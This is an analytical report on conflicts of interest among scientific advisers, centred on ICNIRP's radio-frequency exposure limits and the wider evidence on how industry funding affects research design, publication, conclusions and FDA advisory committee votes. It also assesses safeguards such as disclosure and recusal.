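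ICNIRP decided that neither tie was a conflict of interest. It gave four reasons: EPRI is independent and non-profit, the consultancy income is small, the grant goes to the university, and the researchers are free to publish. The first reason is weak, because a non-profit organisation can still depend on an industry's money. The second is good, because 3 per cent of income is unlikely to sway anyone much. The fourth overstates the researchers' freedom under the contract. According to the wording that de Vocht copied into the form, the university needs EPRI's written authorisation to publish the results, except in a peer-reviewed article "in collaboration with EPRI".

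De Vocht's tie to the electricity industry has little to do with mobile phones, but ICNIRP also has a project group working on guidelines for low-frequency fields, which include those around power lines. ICNIRP approved the declaration without asking de Vocht to withdraw from anything. The tie is a conflict of interest under the Institute of Medicine committee's definition, which requires only that circumstances create a risk of undue influence, though it is mild and was openly declared.

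The other declarations contain less. Anke Huss of Utrecht University reported no commercial income, grants or investments. Less than 10 per cent of her income comes from chairing the Swedish radiation authority's expert group on electromagnetic fields, and ICNIRP saw no conflict because it regards the organisations she advises as independent and non-profit. In 2007 Huss led a study that linked industry funding to the results of mobile-phone experiments, so a body controlled by the industry would be unlikely to choose her. ICNIRP has also published a declaration by another Commission member that lists no paid consultancy, and a similar one by a member of the expert group.

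### Past industry money and the charge of capture

Critics also point to research that industry paid for earlier in members' careers. The current declarations don't show this funding because the form covers only 2022 to 2025. Biographies show some earlier industry ties. Seungyoung Ahn, an electrical engineer in the expert group, worked for Samsung Electronics from 2005 to 2009, more than a decade before ICNIRP elected him. ICNIRP's ban on industry employees covers only current jobs.

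An old grant or job is a much weaker tie than a current salary, because the company can no longer take the money away. It matters more if the researcher hopes for another grant, or if companies' funding choices helped decide who became an expert. Both are plausible, but a list of old grants does not show that either is true.

In June 2020 two members of the European Parliament, Klaus Buchner and Michèle Rivasi, published a report that accused ICNIRP of conflicts of interest and "corporate capture". According to Microwave News, a specialist newsletter also critical of ICNIRP, they wanted to disband the Commission and replace it with a new public panel. Nordhagen and Flydal overstate the report's authority by calling it "an EU report", since the two members commissioned and published it themselves. Both belonged to parties with environmental programmes, and they also attacked "the push for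 5G" in the report's title.

ICNIRP has denied such charges. When John William Frank, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, argued for precaution over 5G in 2021, ICNIRP's *Misconceptions clarification* (2021) called his claims about its members false and unsupported. The journal gave ICNIRP only 400 words to reply, and it used all of them on conflicts of interest, which suggests it took the accusation seriously. ICNIRP's 2022 statement then described the rules in detail.

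Capture is the hardest charge to prove. Past grants are at most evidence of an opportunity for influence, which falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's test. ICNIRP's view that only heating matters is convenient for phone companies, but that does not show how its members came to hold it.

### The same people on several panels

The same specialists often advise several of the official bodies that assess radio waves. The table gives six examples, taken from ICNIRP's biographies and the experts' declarations.

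| Expert | Position at ICNIRP | Other official work on electromagnetic fields |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Karipidis | Vice-chair | Australia's radiation-protection agency; lead author of a WHO-commissioned review of brain cancer |
| Anke Huss | Commission member | Dutch Health Council; chair of the Swedish authority's expert group |
| Frank de Vocht | Commission member | The same Swedish group; a British government advisory committee; formerly the Dutch Health Council's group |
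| Gunnhild Oftedal | Commission member | WHO's assessment of the health risks of radio waves |
| Sarah Loughran | Expert group member | Australia's radiation-protection agency; the WHO evaluation committee |
| Martin Röösli | Former Commission member | Chair of the Swiss government's expert group; German and Swedish advisory groups; co-author of the brain-cancer review |

None of these posts is a commercial tie. ICNIRP considers collaboration between scientific bodies important for a consistent system of protection, and a small country may struggle to find enough specialists who don't already advise someone else. But agreement between two panels is less informative when they share members. A minister who reads that WHO's reviewers, ICNIRP and the Swedish, Dutch and Australian authorities all reach the same conclusion could easily think that five separate groups have checked the evidence.

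ICNIRP made this mistake easier to make in its 2020 guidelines, which based their health assessment on existing literature reviews. It described the most important of these, a 2014 WHO document, as an "independent review". Nordhagen and Flydal found that five of the six people in the document's core group belonged to ICNIRP and that three of them also wrote the 2020 guidelines. Even if the document was correct, it was therefore not independent of ICNIRP. It was also only a consultation draft, which WHO never completed and which carried a request not to cite it.

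Membership of ICNIRP can itself be a secondary interest. According to Nordhagen and Flydal, an ethics board at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm concluded in 2008 that researchers should declare their membership when they give opinions on electromagnetic fields and health. This seems right, because a scientist who helped set a limit has a reputation to lose if another panel finds it too high.

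Outsiders also can't tell whether the selection process excludes dissenters. Microwave News pointed out after the 2023 election that ICNIRP had not named the nominees, so nobody could see whether it had considered anyone who thinks radiation too weak to heat tissue can be harmful. The newsletter added that the Commission had no members from Russia or China, which have large research programmes and stricter limits.

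### The self-citation study

Nordhagen and Flydal also tried to measure how far ICNIRP's 2020 guidelines depended on work by people connected to the Commission. They went through the 158 documents that the guidelines cite and looked for authors who had ever belonged to the Commission or its expert group. They added everyone who had co-written a cited document with one of these people, then the co-authors of those co-authors, and so on until the network was complete.

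People in the network had written 91 of the 158 documents: 78 journal papers, seven literature reviews and six ICNIRP publications. Nordhagen and Flydal set aside 52 of the remaining documents as technical, because they dealt with subjects such as body temperature or dose calculation. That left 15 papers about radio waves and health by people outside the network. ICNIRP had cited four of these in support of its view and rejected the evidence in the other 11.

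They then looked for the smallest group of people who had between them helped to write everything the network produced, and found that 17 were enough. Ten of the 17 had belonged to ICNIRP, and six had written the guidelines. One worked in a Motorola laboratory. This overlap was less apparent from the first authors alone, since the 78 papers had 45 different first authors and only eight of them had ICNIRP connections.

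The counts are useful, but several choices made the circle look tighter than it was.

- Nordhagen and Flydal excluded 21 papers by outsiders on modelling how the body absorbs radio waves, but kept the network's own papers on the same subject. Of the network's 78 papers, 47 appear in what they themselves call the "highly technical" appendix. With the technical documents left out, the network wrote 86 per cent of the references. With them included, it wrote 58 per cent.
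- A paper could enter the network through a chain of co-authors. Of the 78 papers, 21 did not have an author who had belonged to ICNIRP.
- A search for the smallest possible group will produce a small number in any field where a few senior researchers sign many papers. Akimasa Hirata, now ICNIRP's chair, co-wrote 27 of the 78. Nordhagen and Flydal did not calculate the figure for guidelines in another field, so it is hard to say whether 17 is unusual.
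- They searched for outside links between ICNIRP and the authors of the four supportive papers, and downgraded two of the papers to "semi-independent" as a result. They do not report a similar search for the 11 papers that ICNIRP rejected.

In the appendix on health effects, Nordhagen and Flydal counted nine papers from the network and ten by outsiders whose evidence ICNIRP rejected, so the network does not dominate the individual studies. But at least one guideline author had served on the committee behind each of the seven literature reviews. The study's strongest result is therefore the overlap between committees rather than the number 17.

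Nordhagen and Flydal are retired researchers who had no funding for the work and declared no conflict of interest, but they take a side in the scientific dispute. They start from the position that most published papers support claims of harm below the heating level, and they discount some of the outsiders' papers partly because the conclusions contradict evidence they find more convincing. They also assume that an ICNIRP member would not support the opposing view in a joint paper, which is part of what they need to prove. ICNIRP's stated method is a partial defence against their criticism, since a body that accepts only replicated effects will cite few papers that report unreplicated ones, whoever wrote them, but it does not explain why ICNIRP called the WHO draft independent.

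### The reviews that WHO commissioned

WHO later commissioned a new series of systematic reviews, in which researchers search for all the relevant studies and grade them by fixed criteria. The review of cancer in people appeared in August 2024. Karipidis and ten co-authors found "moderate certainty evidence" that mobile-phone use probably does not increase the risk of brain tumours, including the common types in adults and those in children. They reached the same conclusion about tumours of the pituitary and salivary glands.

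Microwave News' *Old Wine in New Bottles* (2024) drew attention to the close ties between many of the review's authors and ICNIRP. Frank and other members of ICBE-EMF attacked the review in a letter to the journal, and Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues replied in *Response to the letter from members of the ICBE-EMF* (2025). The main scientific argument was about heavy users. The critics preferred another analysis, in which people with more than 896 hours of lifetime calls had 1.59 times the odds of a brain tumour. Karipidis and colleagues replied that the cut-off was arbitrary and that these figures came from studies that asked patients to recall their phone use, which people with a brain tumour may overestimate, especially in the highest category.

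Karipidis and colleagues put more trust in studies that recorded phone use before anyone became ill, and in national cancer statistics, which have not shown a noticeable rise in brain tumours since mobile phones became common. Both have limits. A large Danish study classified people by whether they held a phone subscription, but only 61 per cent of subscribers were regular users, and 16 per cent of non-subscribers were users too. The Danish researchers estimated that such errors would make a true relative risk of 1.5 look like 1.2. Karipidis and colleagues called this a slight dilution, but it would hide three-fifths of the increase. The cancer statistics would not yet show a rise in tumours that take more than 15 or 20 years to develop. Still, several methods with different weaknesses support the same conclusion, and "moderate certainty" seems a fair description.

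Each side also accused the other of conflicts of interest. Frank and colleagues alleged that some of the review's authors had links to the telecommunications industry, which Karipidis and colleagues flatly denied. Their declarations are a little less conclusive than that denial. One author, Mark Elwood, reported that commercial groups had paid for some of his past advice and that he had given some of it without knowing who the client was. Karipidis and colleagues accused several critics of undeclared conflicts, citing two articles that de Vocht had co-written. By the time they replied, de Vocht was on the Commission with Karipidis.

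By contrast, the review *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (Mevissen and colleagues, 2025) found high-certainty evidence that, in male rats, radio waves increased gliomas (brain tumours) and malignant schwannomas of the heart (tumours that grow from the sheath around nerves). This finding concerns hazard, not how likely a phone is to cause cancer in a person. In the American experiment, the rats absorbed up to 6 watts per kilogram across their whole bodies, which is 75 times the limit for the public and above the level at which ICNIRP recognises harm from heating.

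The animal review suggests that overlapping panels do not always produce the conclusions ICNIRP prefers. WHO commissioned it in the same series as the brain-cancer review, and Mevissen had earlier written for the Swiss expert group that Röösli chairs. ICBE-EMF told WHO in October 2025 to discard the whole series and start again, according to Microwave News' *WHO Gets an 'F' on RF* (2025).

### Whether the limits are right

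Critics can't tell from ICNIRP's membership and reference lists whether it is right that weak radio waves are harmless. Even if it is right, the field would have few specialists, who would sit on several panels and cite one another, and a body that elects its own members would rarely elect someone who rejected its main conclusion. Outsiders would see much the same pattern if ICNIRP were wrong.

Members' commercial ties, ICNIRP's overlap with other panels and its closed selection process all affect how much confidence its advice deserves. The commercial ties matter least, since the current ones appear few and small. The overlap matters more, because it leaves governments with fewer independent opinions than they seem to have. Closed selection could also help a shared mistake survive, because new members need the approval of people who have already defended the limits, and ICNIRP does not publish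 the names of those it turned down. A government could reasonably keep the limits and still ask for a review by scientists who have never served on ICNIRP or the panels that share its members.

Only research on exposure and disease can show that the limits are too high. Scientists in Japan and Korea have collaborated on an animal study to check the American rat results. If rats developed the same tumours at doses too low to heat them, ICNIRP would have the kind of replicated effect it asks for. The neurosurgeon Young Hwan Ahn, a researcher who has experience of that collaboration, joined ICNIRP in 2024, so critics are unlikely to accept a negative result unless they can examine the data themselves.

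## Does industry money change which hazards are measured and reported?

ICNIRP's critics could list old industry grants but could not show what effect the money had. Researchers have tried to measure such effects, mostly in medicine, by looking for a funding effect, a statistical link between who paid for a study and what it reports. Funding can affect the choice of question, the design of the study, the analysis, the decision to publish, the wording of the conclusion and the vote of an expert panel, all without anyone writing anything false. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others, and most of it is about whether medicines work, not whether products do harm.

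### The choice of question

A company that pays for research usually wants to learn something that will help it sell a product. Some hazards may therefore go unstudied, which leaves no finding to report or hide. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) is a scoping review of studies, from any field, on how sponsors influence research topics. It maps those studies without combining their results into one estimate, so it has no effect size or confidence interval. The University of Sydney (2018), where Fabbri worked, reported that 19 of the 36 articles reviewed showed companies favouring research on products, processes or activities they could sell. Fabbri and colleagues concluded that corporate interests can draw research away from the questions that matter most for public health.

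Another survey by Fabbri, described in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, covered projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40 per cent of them dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of conditions such as obesity and diabetes, and 10 per cent dealt with highly processed food. Even if every project was sound, a committee that reviewed them would have found much more evidence about exercise than about highly processed food.

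The same thing can happen when a company funds a university and leaves the research to academics. Canada legalised cannabis in October 2018, and a month later two universities announced research chairs sponsored by cannabis companies. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* lists the chairs' topics, which included the drug's medicinal potential, the genetics of plants suited to cold climates, and laboratory methods for producing its compounds, but none of its harms.

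Sometimes the commercial purpose of a trial is explicit. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) describes a trial that Merck ran on its painkiller Vioxx after the drug was on sale. Its stated purpose was to show that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than an older drug. Merck's chief scientist counted it among the company's "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

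Companies naturally study their own products, but this distorts the overall body of research only if public funders neglect other questions or scientists drop them to attract company money. According to *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, some researchers have found that links with industry skew academic research towards private needs, while others have found no significant skew. Both groups relied on surveys, interviews and case studies, which may miss influences on topic choice that scientists don't notice themselves. Although it is easy to show that a particular sponsor's portfolio is lopsided, it is therefore very hard to say how many hazards have gone unstudied as a result.

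### Study design

Whoever designs an experiment decides who takes part, what dose they get and what the researchers measure. *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects of Mobile Phone Use* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) offers the most direct evidence on how these choices vary with funding in studies of possible hazards. Huss and her co-author Martin Röösli later served on ICNIRP.

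Huss and colleagues collected 59 laboratory experiments in which researchers exposed volunteers to phone radiation and measured outcomes such as brain activity, mental performance, hormones or symptoms. The telecommunications industry alone had paid for 12 of the experiments, public agencies or charities for 11, and a mixture including industry for 14. The other 22 papers did not name a funder. Huss and colleagues excluded another study because its funder made devices that shield people from radiation. Such a company profits from evidence of harm, so commercial funding does not always favour findings of safety.

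Four of the 12 industry-funded experiments reported at least one statistically significant effect, compared with nine of the 11 publicly funded ones. An effect counted as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. The odds ratio is 0.11, where 1 would mean no difference between the groups. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 0.02 to 0.78. It is wide because the comparison rests on only 23 experiments, so the true gap could be very large or fairly small.

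The experiments also differed in design, which could have affected their results. Researchers placed the antenna next to the ear, where people hold a phone, in eight of the 11 publicly funded experiments but only four of the 12 industry ones. No industry experiment tested mental performance, but three of the publicly funded experiments and eight of those with mixed funding did. Other differences should have made an effect easier to find in the industry experiments, which had a median exposure of 180 minutes, compared with 20 minutes in the publicly funded ones, and reported a median of 17.5 outcomes, compared with 10.

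The industry result is more puzzling given how many outcomes those experiments measured. If phones had no effect and the outcomes were independent, an experiment with 17 or 18 outcomes would have nearly a 60 per cent chance of at least one significant result by luck. Only a third of the industry experiments had one. Outcomes measured on the same people are not independent, so the expected share would be lower, but the low count suggests that design may not be the whole explanation. By the same arithmetic, a publicly funded experiment with 10 outcomes would have about a 40 per cent chance of a significant result by luck, so the nine that had one cannot all be counted as evidence of harm.

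An important choice in designing a drug trial is what to compare the drug with. *The intersections of industry* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials used a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. None of these comparisons can show that a competitor's drug is better. However, a placebo is not always the company's preference. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, recommends testing new antidepressants against both a placebo and the current standard treatment.

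Sponsors are also not responsible for every weak design. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. All but three reported only surrogate outcomes, measurements that stand in for the illnesses patients care about. Ninety-seven of the trials declared no industry funding, so the practice was also common in trials without a declared industry sponsor.

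*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, tested whether ordinary design flaws explain the funding effect in medicine. The review was published by Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of health research, and combined results from 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to have favourable results on whether the product worked (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). At that ratio, if 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 63 in every 100 sponsored studies would.

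Sponsored studies were no worse than other studies on most of the standard checks, such as whether researchers had allocated patients to treatments at random. They more often kept patients and staff unaware of who was receiving which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias comes from something these checks do not capture. One source may be the choice of comparison drug, because even a properly randomised and blinded trial can favour the sponsor's drug by comparing it with a poor competitor.

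The review's evidence on harms is much weaker. Its estimate was 1.37, but it came from four papers and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93. Lundh and colleagues described the harms results as "similar" and graded the evidence as very low quality. "Unknown" would have been more accurate, since the interval is wide enough that sponsored studies could be much more or much less reassuring about harms than other studies.

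### How a hazard can go missing

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a solvent in household paint causes serious breathing trouble, but only in the one person in ten who has sensitive airways. Without the solvent, 2 per cent of people in both the sensitive and non-sensitive groups need hospital treatment for breathing trouble each year. Among sensitive people who use the paint, 6 per cent do. If a million people use it, 100,000 of them are sensitive, and the solvent sends an extra 4,000 people to hospital every year.

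The table shows four studies the manufacturer could pay for. Each compares 1,000 people who use the paint with 1,000 who do not, and the extra risk is proportional to the dose.

| Study | Expected cases with the solvent | Expected cases without it | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only rashes and headaches | Not counted | Not counted | None |
| Sensitive people, at a quarter of the usual dose | 30 | 20 | About 30% |
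| A cross-section of the public, at the usual dose | 24 | 20 | About 9% |
| Sensitive people, at the usual dose | 60 | 20 | Over 99% |

The first study does not cover the hazard. The low-dose study would usually miss it, because the dose adds only ten cases. In the study of the general public, the 900 people without sensitive airways contribute 18 cases and the 100 sensitive people contribute six, so the average hides the tripled risk to the sensitive group. All three papers could truthfully report no statistically significant increase in the harms they measured, and a committee might see them together as strong evidence of safety.

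There are innocent reasons for each design. Exposing people with sensitive airways to the full dose may be unethical, and a study of the general public is a sensible way to estimate the average effect. An outsider therefore can't infer a bad motive from one study. A reader could still ask for the confidence interval in the study of the public. It would run from about 0.9 percentage points fewer cases to 1.7 points more, on a base of 2 per cent, so the study settled little. Separate results for sensitive people would show about six cases against two, which is too few to prove anything but enough to justify another study.

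### Analysis and publication

Once the data are collected, someone decides which outcomes to put first, how to treat participants who dropped out and whether to report subgroups. Outsiders rarely see this stage. Of the 95 statin trials that declared industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role. In 19 of those, the sponsor had been involved, for example by supplying the drug, analysing the data or writing the paper.

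*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides a more recent test, covering 409 industry-sponsored trials, only five of which had data available to others. The results favoured the sponsor in 92.7 per cent of the trials that only company analysts had worked on and in 87.4 per cent of the rest. The odds ratio was 1.8, with an interval of 0.9 to 3.9, so the difference could be due to chance. The best evidence about analysis comes from documents that companies did not intend to publish. *The intersections of industry* includes research on internal company documents about the drug gabapentin among its evidence that published reports of sponsored trials can depart from the original plans.

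Publication is easier to study because the FDA reviews trials that never reach a journal. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022) compares the agency's reviews of four newer antidepressants with the published record. Of 30 trials, 15 had negative outcomes. Six of those 15 remained unpublished, two were misreported as positive, and seven (47 per cent) were reported as negative. For older antidepressants, only 11 per cent of negative trials had been reported as negative, so reporting has improved a good deal.

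This does not isolate the effect of the sponsor's money, since academics also leave disappointing results unpublished. Ordinary comparisons of sponsored and independent trials don't isolate it either, because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. Because different funders have often tested the same drugs against each other, Oostrom could compare their results while holding the drugs constant. For example, Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12. It came out ahead in one of the three trials with other funding.

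Oostrom found that, across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its own maker was involved in the trial than when researchers tested it against the same drugs without that involvement. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35. She also confirmed suspicions that, in ordinary comparisons, companies test more effective drugs and compare them with weaker ones. Neither practice can explain the 49 per cent difference, because both sets of trials compared the same drugs.

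Most of the gap closed when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. She found no sign that sponsors gained an advantage through trial length, dose or choice of patients, although trials may differ in ways that nobody recorded. For these drugs, companies seem to have influenced the evidence mainly by choosing which completed trials to publish.

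A designated evaluator that relies on published papers will miss whatever those papers leave out, even if none of its members has ever taken money from a company. An agency that can demand every trial, as the FDA can when a company applies for approval, is much less likely to have this problem, whatever its members' ties.

### The wording of the conclusion

Conclusions matter because many readers see only the title and the summary. The Cochrane review found that sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely as others to have favourable overall conclusions (confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). Some of that difference follows from their more favourable results, but their conclusions were also 0.83 times as likely as those of other studies to agree with the results (0.70 to 0.98). Only six papers had examined this agreement, and the upper end of the interval is close to no difference.

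The mobile-phone experiments show how much room researchers have in interpreting their results. Four of the 12 industry experiments contained a significant effect, but researchers interpreted only one as showing that radiation did something. Five of the 12 titles announced that there was no effect, and none announced that there was one. Researchers without industry money also played down isolated findings. Nine of the 11 publicly funded experiments contained a significant effect, and researchers interpreted it as real in five. A scientist who finds one significant result among 17 is often right to ignore it, so the wording alone does not establish a bias.

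Outsiders rarely learn how a sponsor influenced a text. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study of Secondhand Tobacco Smoke* could reconstruct one case only because millions of pages of internal tobacco industry documents had become public. It advises readers to look for subtle influence on how results are presented, especially when the industry is trying to affect regulation. Most industries have never had to open their files, and the tobacco companies may have been unusually determined, so their conduct shows what a sponsor can do but gives little indication of how often others do it.

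### The votes of expert panels

The FDA often asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about a drug, though it doesn't have to follow their advice. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It compared members who had financial ties to the company whose drug was under review with members who had no ties to any affected company.

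| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the applicant's favour | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Applicant and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 0.77 to 1.75 |
| Advisory board of the applicant only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 1.6 to 15 |

The intervals are calculated from the p-values. The Incidental Economist's *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) converted the odds into probabilities. The average member had a 52 per cent chance of voting for the applicant, compared with 63 per cent for members with ties only to the applicant and 84 per cent for those who served only on the applicant's advisory board.

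The type of tie mattered too. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), members who owned a stake only in the applicant, or gave paid talks only for it, were also more likely to support it. Members paid speaking or similar fees by both the applicant and its competitors were less likely to support it than members with no ties. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike" and that simply counting them would lose some good along with the bad.

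Ties to several companies could plausibly do less damage. An expert with five clients has less to lose by annoying one of them, and approval of one client's drug may hurt the other four. Companies may also compete to hire the most knowledgeable people, whose judgement would be better than average with or without the fees. However, the contrast is uncertain because the two intervals for general ties overlap widely, so the data are compatible with the same modest bias in both groups. The result for advisory boards is more striking, but its interval is very wide.

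Even if the contrast is real, it applies to votes on one company's product. Ties to rival companies can offset each other when approval for one is bad for another, but not when a decision affects the whole industry in the same way, as ICNIRP's exposure limits do. A member who advises every phone company has no favourite among them but may still have a reason to prefer a lenient limit. The same would be true of a panel that sets test requirements for all developers in a field.

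A 2005 committee vote on painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors came close to this situation, because the committee was assessing the risks of three competing drugs together. According to an article reproduced by Public Citizen, an American consumer group, members who had received consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. This was one meeting, and critics noticed it because the numbers were so dramatic, but it shows that individual votes can change an outcome.

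Other researchers have found little or no bias among members. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022 and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts had between 3.0 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The conflicts may not be the cause, however, because speakers choose to attend, and a patient who has done well on a drug may both speak for it and work with its maker.

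Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, present the most serious challenge. They found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise predicted votes better than either measure of conflict. After an act of Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, average expertise dropped sharply and votes for approval rose. Approval votes should have fallen if the excluded members had been favoring approval, although the mix of drugs under review may also have changed.

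Biased votes do not necessarily affect a committee's final recommendation. Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, compared committee decisions with share price movements, assuming that investors had almost the same information as the members. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported that committees with conflicts made up most of the sample but only 42 per cent of the approvals that surprised the market. These committees recommended approval 70.0 per cent of the time, compared with 69.1 per cent for committees without conflicts.

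This is weaker evidence than it appears. Investors who know that a committee has friendly members will expect a friendly vote, so their lack of surprise doesn't show that the vote was unbiased. Combining all conflicts also hides the fact that committees whose conflicts favoured the drug recommended approval 80.0 per cent of the time, compared with 67.7 per cent for committees whose conflicts did not. The FDA went on to approve even more drugs in the first group, which could mean that those drugs were better or that the vote influenced the agency. As Gaffney pointed out, nobody checked which drugs later had safety problems.

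### Is money the cause?

Oostrom's comparison addresses the objection that companies back products that already look good. That objection is also weak for the mobile-phone experiments, because every funder was testing broadly the same kind of radiation. A company could still have chosen to measure outcomes it expected the radiation not to affect, but that would be money influencing what gets measured.

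The possibility that better-funded studies are simply better is harder to dismiss, and it applies differently to benefits and harms. If sponsored drug trials are more careful, they should exaggerate benefits less, yet they report larger benefits, so quality can't easily explain the funding effect for drugs. In hazard studies, however, careful work produces fewer false alarms, so a well-run industry laboratory would report fewer harmful effects even if nobody interfered.

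Huss and colleagues adjusted for four aspects of study quality, one at a time. The odds ratio stayed between 0.04 and 0.14, and the confidence interval excluded 1 every time. The industry-funded experiments were also not clearly of higher quality. More of them had adequate randomisation, but only one of the 12 kept both participants and assessors unaware of the exposure, compared with three of the 11 publicly funded ones. Still, 59 experiments are too few to adjust for several differences at once. Huss and colleagues also conceded that public funders might favour researchers with an environmental agenda, in which case the publicly funded experiments would exaggerate the effects.

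The experiments with mixed funding were the best conducted, and ten of the 14 reported a significant effect, close to the share in the publicly funded group. There was a similar pattern in the study of the most-cited trials, where results favoured the sponsor in 92.1 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and 80.2 per cent of those that also had other funders (odds ratio 2.9, interval 1.5 to 5.4). Other funders may restrain the company, or companies may choose to fund trials of their most promising products alone.

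Panel votes are also hard to interpret because companies choose their advisers. A company is likely to invite researchers who already think well of its drug, and they might vote for it even without being paid. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) proposes a statistical model to separate this bias from expertise, which may also be associated with industry ties. If companies mainly recruit people who agree with them, banning the payments would change few votes, but a tie would still be a useful warning that the panel leans towards the applicant.

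These objections weaken the evidence for the publication effect least, because the effect remains when the drugs are the same and researchers can see it directly by comparing journals with the FDA's files. Bias among members who advise only the applicant is plausible but could partly reflect whom companies hire. For hazards, the link between funding and results in the phone experiments remains after the adjustments that Huss and colleagues could make, but its size is very uncertain. Settling the question would require assigning funders at random, as researchers have done with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

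## Which safeguards are used, and which have been shown to work?

The most common safeguards against commercial ties have some of the weakest evidence. Official panels routinely ask members to declare their interests, although some laboratory experiments have found that declarations make advice worse. The best field evidence supports a much rarer measure, in which someone other than the company being evaluated chooses, pays and checks the evaluator.

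### Disclosure

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks of pesticides, additives and other substances in food for the European Union. The *Decision of the Executive Director of the European Food Safety Authority* (2025) requires experts to declare their interests every year and within 45 days of any change, and the declarations must be "true, accurate and up to date". Experts list interests from the past five years, including those of a spouse or dependent relative, and indicate what share of their income a role provides. EFSA publishes the declarations on its website. At the start of each meeting, experts also declare any new interests related to the agenda.

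Disclosure is cheap, and it lets a panel keep its best-informed members. But it leaves readers to work out how far to discount what a conflicted expert tells them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people can do this. According to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, 146 students took part, and the task was to value six jars of coins worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Some students were estimators, who saw the jars briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and send the estimators a suggested value. Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy* describes the three versions of the experiment:

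- The adviser earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, so their interests matched.
- The adviser earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the estimator did not know this.
- The adviser earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the estimator knew.

Advisers whose interests matched the estimators' suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $24. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure increased the advisers' earnings and reduced the estimators'.

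Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives several reasons why this might happen. An adviser who expects the listener to discount a figure may inflate it. An adviser may also feel free to exaggerate once the listener has been warned. Listeners also find it hard to ignore a number after hearing it. In one experiment Cain cites, people's guesses at the date of Attila the Hun's defeat drifted towards a number they had just calculated from their own telephone numbers. In further studies, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that both of the first two reasons could lead advisers to give more biased advice. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, add that people who learn of a conflict may trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation.

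The coin-jar task is very different from toxicology, and later experiments have had mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust*, accept that disclosure has worked in some of them, but argue that those experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. Bias in medicine is usually harder to see. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers a reputation to protect and concluded that compulsory disclosure could still make matters worse, and that it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. A sole designated evaluator has no competitors, so its users can't rely on competition in place of disclosure.

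The experiments are also closer to a patient consulting a doctor than to a government appointing a panel. Unlike a patient, who has to guess how much to discount the advice, a government can read the declarations before deciding who should sit on the panel. For a designated evaluator, this screening is the most useful thing about disclosure, but it works only if the declarations are true. EFSA checks a random sample twice a year and can ask for an expert's tax declaration. It can dismiss anyone it finds concealed a conflict and ban them from its work for up to ten years.

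### Recusal and exclusion

EFSA's officials use the declarations to decide whether an expert should be "excluded from the discussion of a specific item on the agenda". Leaving the discussion is a stronger safeguard than abstaining from the vote, since a respected member can persuade colleagues without voting. EFSA treats experts' own research similarly. An expert whose study is one of many under review can join the group but must leave when her colleagues assess it. She can't join if her study is the main subject.

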